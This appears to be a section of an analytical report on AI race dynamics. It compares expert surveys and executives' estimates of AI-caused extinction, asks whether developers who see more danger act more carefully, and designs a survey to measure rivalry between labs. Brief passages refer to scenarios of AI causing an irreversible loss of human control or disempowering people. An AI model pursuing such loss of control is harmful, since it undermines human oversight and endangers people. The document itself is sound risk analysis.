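The largest survey of AI researchers dates from 2023 and had 2,778 participants. Of these, 1,321 estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because some people gave very large figures. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that four different wordings of the question produced similar results, with medians of 5% for three and 10% for one.

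The choice of participants matters more than the wording of the question. The audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a similar question. People who fear AI are more likely to attend such an event and may also be more likely to finish a survey about AI.

The 2023 survey is also old for such a fast-moving field. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* contains newer forecasts, collected between 19 May and 10 June 2026 from AI experts, superforecasters (people with an exceptional forecasting record) and members of the public. They estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI will have killed over a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert's estimate was 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly.

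The gap between the two scenarios is more useful for race models than either figure. The chance of avoiding such a catastrophe falls from 98% with slow progress to 90% with rapid progress, a proportional fall of 8.2%. A developer with a 25% chance of winning and full enmity would accept that fall if it raised its chance of winning by 2.2 percentage points. With an enmity of 0.2, it would need an increase of 38 points. The 8.2% fall overstates the stakes of a single decision, because no developer alone can turn slow progress into rapid progress. The scenarios may also differ in ways other than speed.

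Broader definitions of catastrophe produce higher estimates. In the same survey, the median expert saw a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. An MIT panel of 272 experts put the likelihood of catastrophe above 10% for 18 of 24 kinds of risk, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The panel counted losses of over $100 billion as a catastrophe, and a company could cause losses that large and survive.

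Estimates by prominent individuals are even harder to compare. The table draws on the Axios articles *Amodei on AI* (2025), *What if they're right?* (2025) and *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

| Person | Reported | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | June 2025 | AI destroys the world | Up to 20% |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% |
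| Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic | September 2026 | Human extinction within ten years | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | September 2026 | Human extinction | 10–20% |

Amodei's figure may cover outcomes much less severe than extinction, although the interviewer asked about the destruction of humanity. Other leaders have mostly avoided giving numbers. Google's Sundar Pichai called the underlying risk "pretty high" in 2025 but was optimistic because he expected people to rally as the danger grew.

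The numbers are also rough. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that a percentage makes an opinion look like a measurement. That is a good reason not to give much weight to the difference between 20% and 25%. But a person's guess can affect what they do even if no data supports it.

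### Do those who see more danger act more carefully?

Prediction 6 is that competitors take less risk when they perceive more of it. The estimates in the table are a poor test of this because they describe the total danger from AI, whoever builds it. A developer deciding whether to hurry should care about how much danger its own haste would add.

Suppose one chief executive puts the chance of disaster at 25%, or 25.5% if her company hurries. Another puts it at 5%, or 9% if his company hurries. In relative terms, hurrying lowers the chance of a safe outcome by 0.7% for her and 4.2% for him. With an enmity of 0.2 and the same odds as in the first example, either would accept a drop of at most 1.2%, so she should hurry and he should not, even though she is more pessimistic.

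Leaders' estimates of total risk show no clear relationship to how their companies behave. Musk and Amodei gave similar figures in 2025, but their companies behave very differently. Amodei's Anthropic has moved staff to safety work and delayed training a model, while Musk's xAI had two or three safety staff at the last count.

Two companies are too few to settle the matter, and five are barely enough. Suppose we ranked five developers by their leaders' estimates of the risk and again by how careful they are. The two rankings could line up in 120 ways, and only five of those are a perfect match or one swap of neighbours away from it. Chance would produce a match that close about 4% of the time, and any weaker match would miss the usual 5% threshold for significance.

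Changes over time fit the prediction somewhat better. In September 2026, Paul Christiano, who was joining OpenAI's board, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). OpenAI had paused some training in August, and Anthropic called for a slower pace in September. But the break-in at Hugging Face had alarmed customers and regulators as well as researchers, so the companies may have been protecting their reputations. And five months after Amodei gave his 25% estimate, Anthropic went against the prediction by dropping its requirement to pause training if its safeguards fell short.

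If leaders really believe these numbers, they may continue because they trust their own care more than their rivals'. This explanation fits Anthropic well, since Amodei has described rivals as reckless and wants everyone to slow down together. Some of the company's own researchers are less confident. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Coxon resigned because he thought neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. A developer that trusts its own care can justify racing even when that care is inadequate, as long as its rivals look worse.

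Leaders may instead believe that others would proceed anyway, so that by stopping they would lose their position and barely reduce the danger. This is plausible for a company with several close competitors. A developer that believes this should also be willing to help an equally careful rival win, much as OpenAI once pledged to do, unless it trusts only itself. Nobody has tested this recently, because no frontier developer has offered to merge with a competitor or join a shared project on those terms.

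The third possibility is that leaders exaggerate the danger for effect, since talk of danger can make a product seem powerful. Axios reports that many people dismissed Hubinger's warning as a blunder or "fear marketing" by a company preparing to go public. But Coxon had just quit his job at Anthropic when he wrote that the fear was not a marketing stunt. According to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he added that executives often play down their fear in public. If he is right, their published estimates are too low. Exaggeration may explain the wording of some warnings, but it is the weakest of the three as a general explanation, because people with little to sell give similar estimates.

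People may also respond less to probabilities than the models assume. When Fernández Domingos and Han raised the maximum risk in their laboratory race from 60% to 90%, players took just as many risks. Executives have far more at stake, but they have to guess the probabilities, which the players knew from the rules.

### What an enmity survey would ask

A single well-designed question could measure enmity directly. Economists already value states of health by asking how large a risk of death people would accept for a cure. The equivalent question for AI would be:

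"A named rival is certain to develop AGI first and safely. You can instead choose a gamble. With probability q, your own organisation develops AGI first and safely. Otherwise, a disaster kills or permanently disempowers most people. How high must q be before you would take the gamble?"

The certain option is worth 1 − e and the gamble is worth q, so enmity, e, is 1 minus the respondent's answer. Someone who insists on 95% has an enmity of 0.05, and someone who would never gamble has an enmity of 0. The survey should ask anyone who prefers the disaster to the certain option to say so. The question needs the word "safely" to separate enmity from distrust.

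The survey should measure distrust separately, by asking how likely a disaster would be if the respondent's organisation won and if each rival won. It should also ask how much a specific shortcut, such as halving the time for safety tests, would improve the odds of winning and how much risk it would add. Researchers could then calculate which shortcuts each respondent ought to accept and compare them with what the organisation did.

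Respondents should answer about several named rivals, both domestic and foreign, and guess how people at those rivals would answer. A developer that overestimates its rivals' enmity may race against a threat that doesn't exist, and correcting that mistake might be easier than reducing real enmity.

The most important respondents would be chief executives, directors, heads of research and the officials who advise national leaders. There are too few of them to guarantee anonymity, and they have reasons to distort their answers. Researchers could also survey senior staff, who know their leaders' views and have less to lose. If individual answers typically varied by 0.3 around the average, surveying about 140 people at each of two companies would reliably detect a difference in enmity of 0.1. Smaller differences would matter less, since few developers would change their behavior because of them.

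Researchers would need to run the survey every year with the same wording to see whether enmity rises after a lawsuit or falls after a joint project. China would be the hardest place to run it. Chinese AI researchers might answer a survey from a university they trust, but the officials whose enmity matters most almost certainly would not.
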